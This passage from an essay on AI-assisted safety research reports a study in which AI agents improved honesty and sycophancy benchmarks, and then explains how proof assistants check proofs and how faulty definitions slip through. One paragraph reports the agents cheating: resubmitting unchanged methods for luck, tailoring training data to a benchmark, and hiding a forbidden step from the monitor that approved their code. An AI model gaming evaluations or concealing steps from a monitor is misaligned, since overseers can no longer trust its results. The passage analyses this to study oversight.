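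The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. For each problem, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the AI, since the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. For this kind of task, an expert client seems to add little by directing the research.

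The experts had already made their main contribution by deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy and how to measure it. Testing on hidden benchmarks can catch methods that work only on the visible ones, but it can't catch a mistaken idea of honesty built into all the benchmarks, just as comparing five studies can't reveal a flaw they share.

The agents sometimes tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues detected this in 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded attempts, or about 38, and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated monitor that approved their code. The true number could be higher, particularly because the monitor was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, and might have missed the same things they did.

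These results support Carlsmith's optimism about research that aims to improve a number. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with harder ones, such as scalable oversight, where no benchmark can replace human judgement.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics offers a stronger check than a benchmark. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Language models can write convincing proofs that are false, but the program checks only the logic. An evaluator can therefore rely on a verified proof without being able to follow it, provided the program works correctly.

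She still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches what she meant. Suppose someone defines a prime as any number above 1 that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, apart from those three numbers themselves. This gives the right answer for every number up to 48, but it also counts 91, which is 7 × 13, as a prime. The program would accept a proof that 91 is prime because that follows from the definition, so checking the proof again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

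The assumptions can be faulty too. Suppose a researcher proves that every AI system meeting certain conditions is safe. If the conditions contradict one another, no system can meet them, and the theorem is true but useless. Reviewers can guard against this by asking for an example that meets the conditions. They can also test a definition on cases they already understand. Someone who knows that 91 is 7 × 13 would catch the faulty definition of a prime, but only if she thought to try 91 or another number like it.

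Reading a theorem and its definitions is usually much less work than following a long proof, so formal checking can greatly reduce what people have to judge. It is most useful when they can state exactly what they want, but nobody has a formal definition of a safe AI system that would let a program determine whether a system is safe.

A proof assistant could help the client in Wentworth's sketch. If she asked for seven mutually perpendicular lines on a flat sheet, the assistant could verify a proof that no such lines exist. But if the formal statement left out the requirement that the lines be on a flat sheet, an AI system could prove that the lines exist in seven-dimensional space, which would not give her a drawing.
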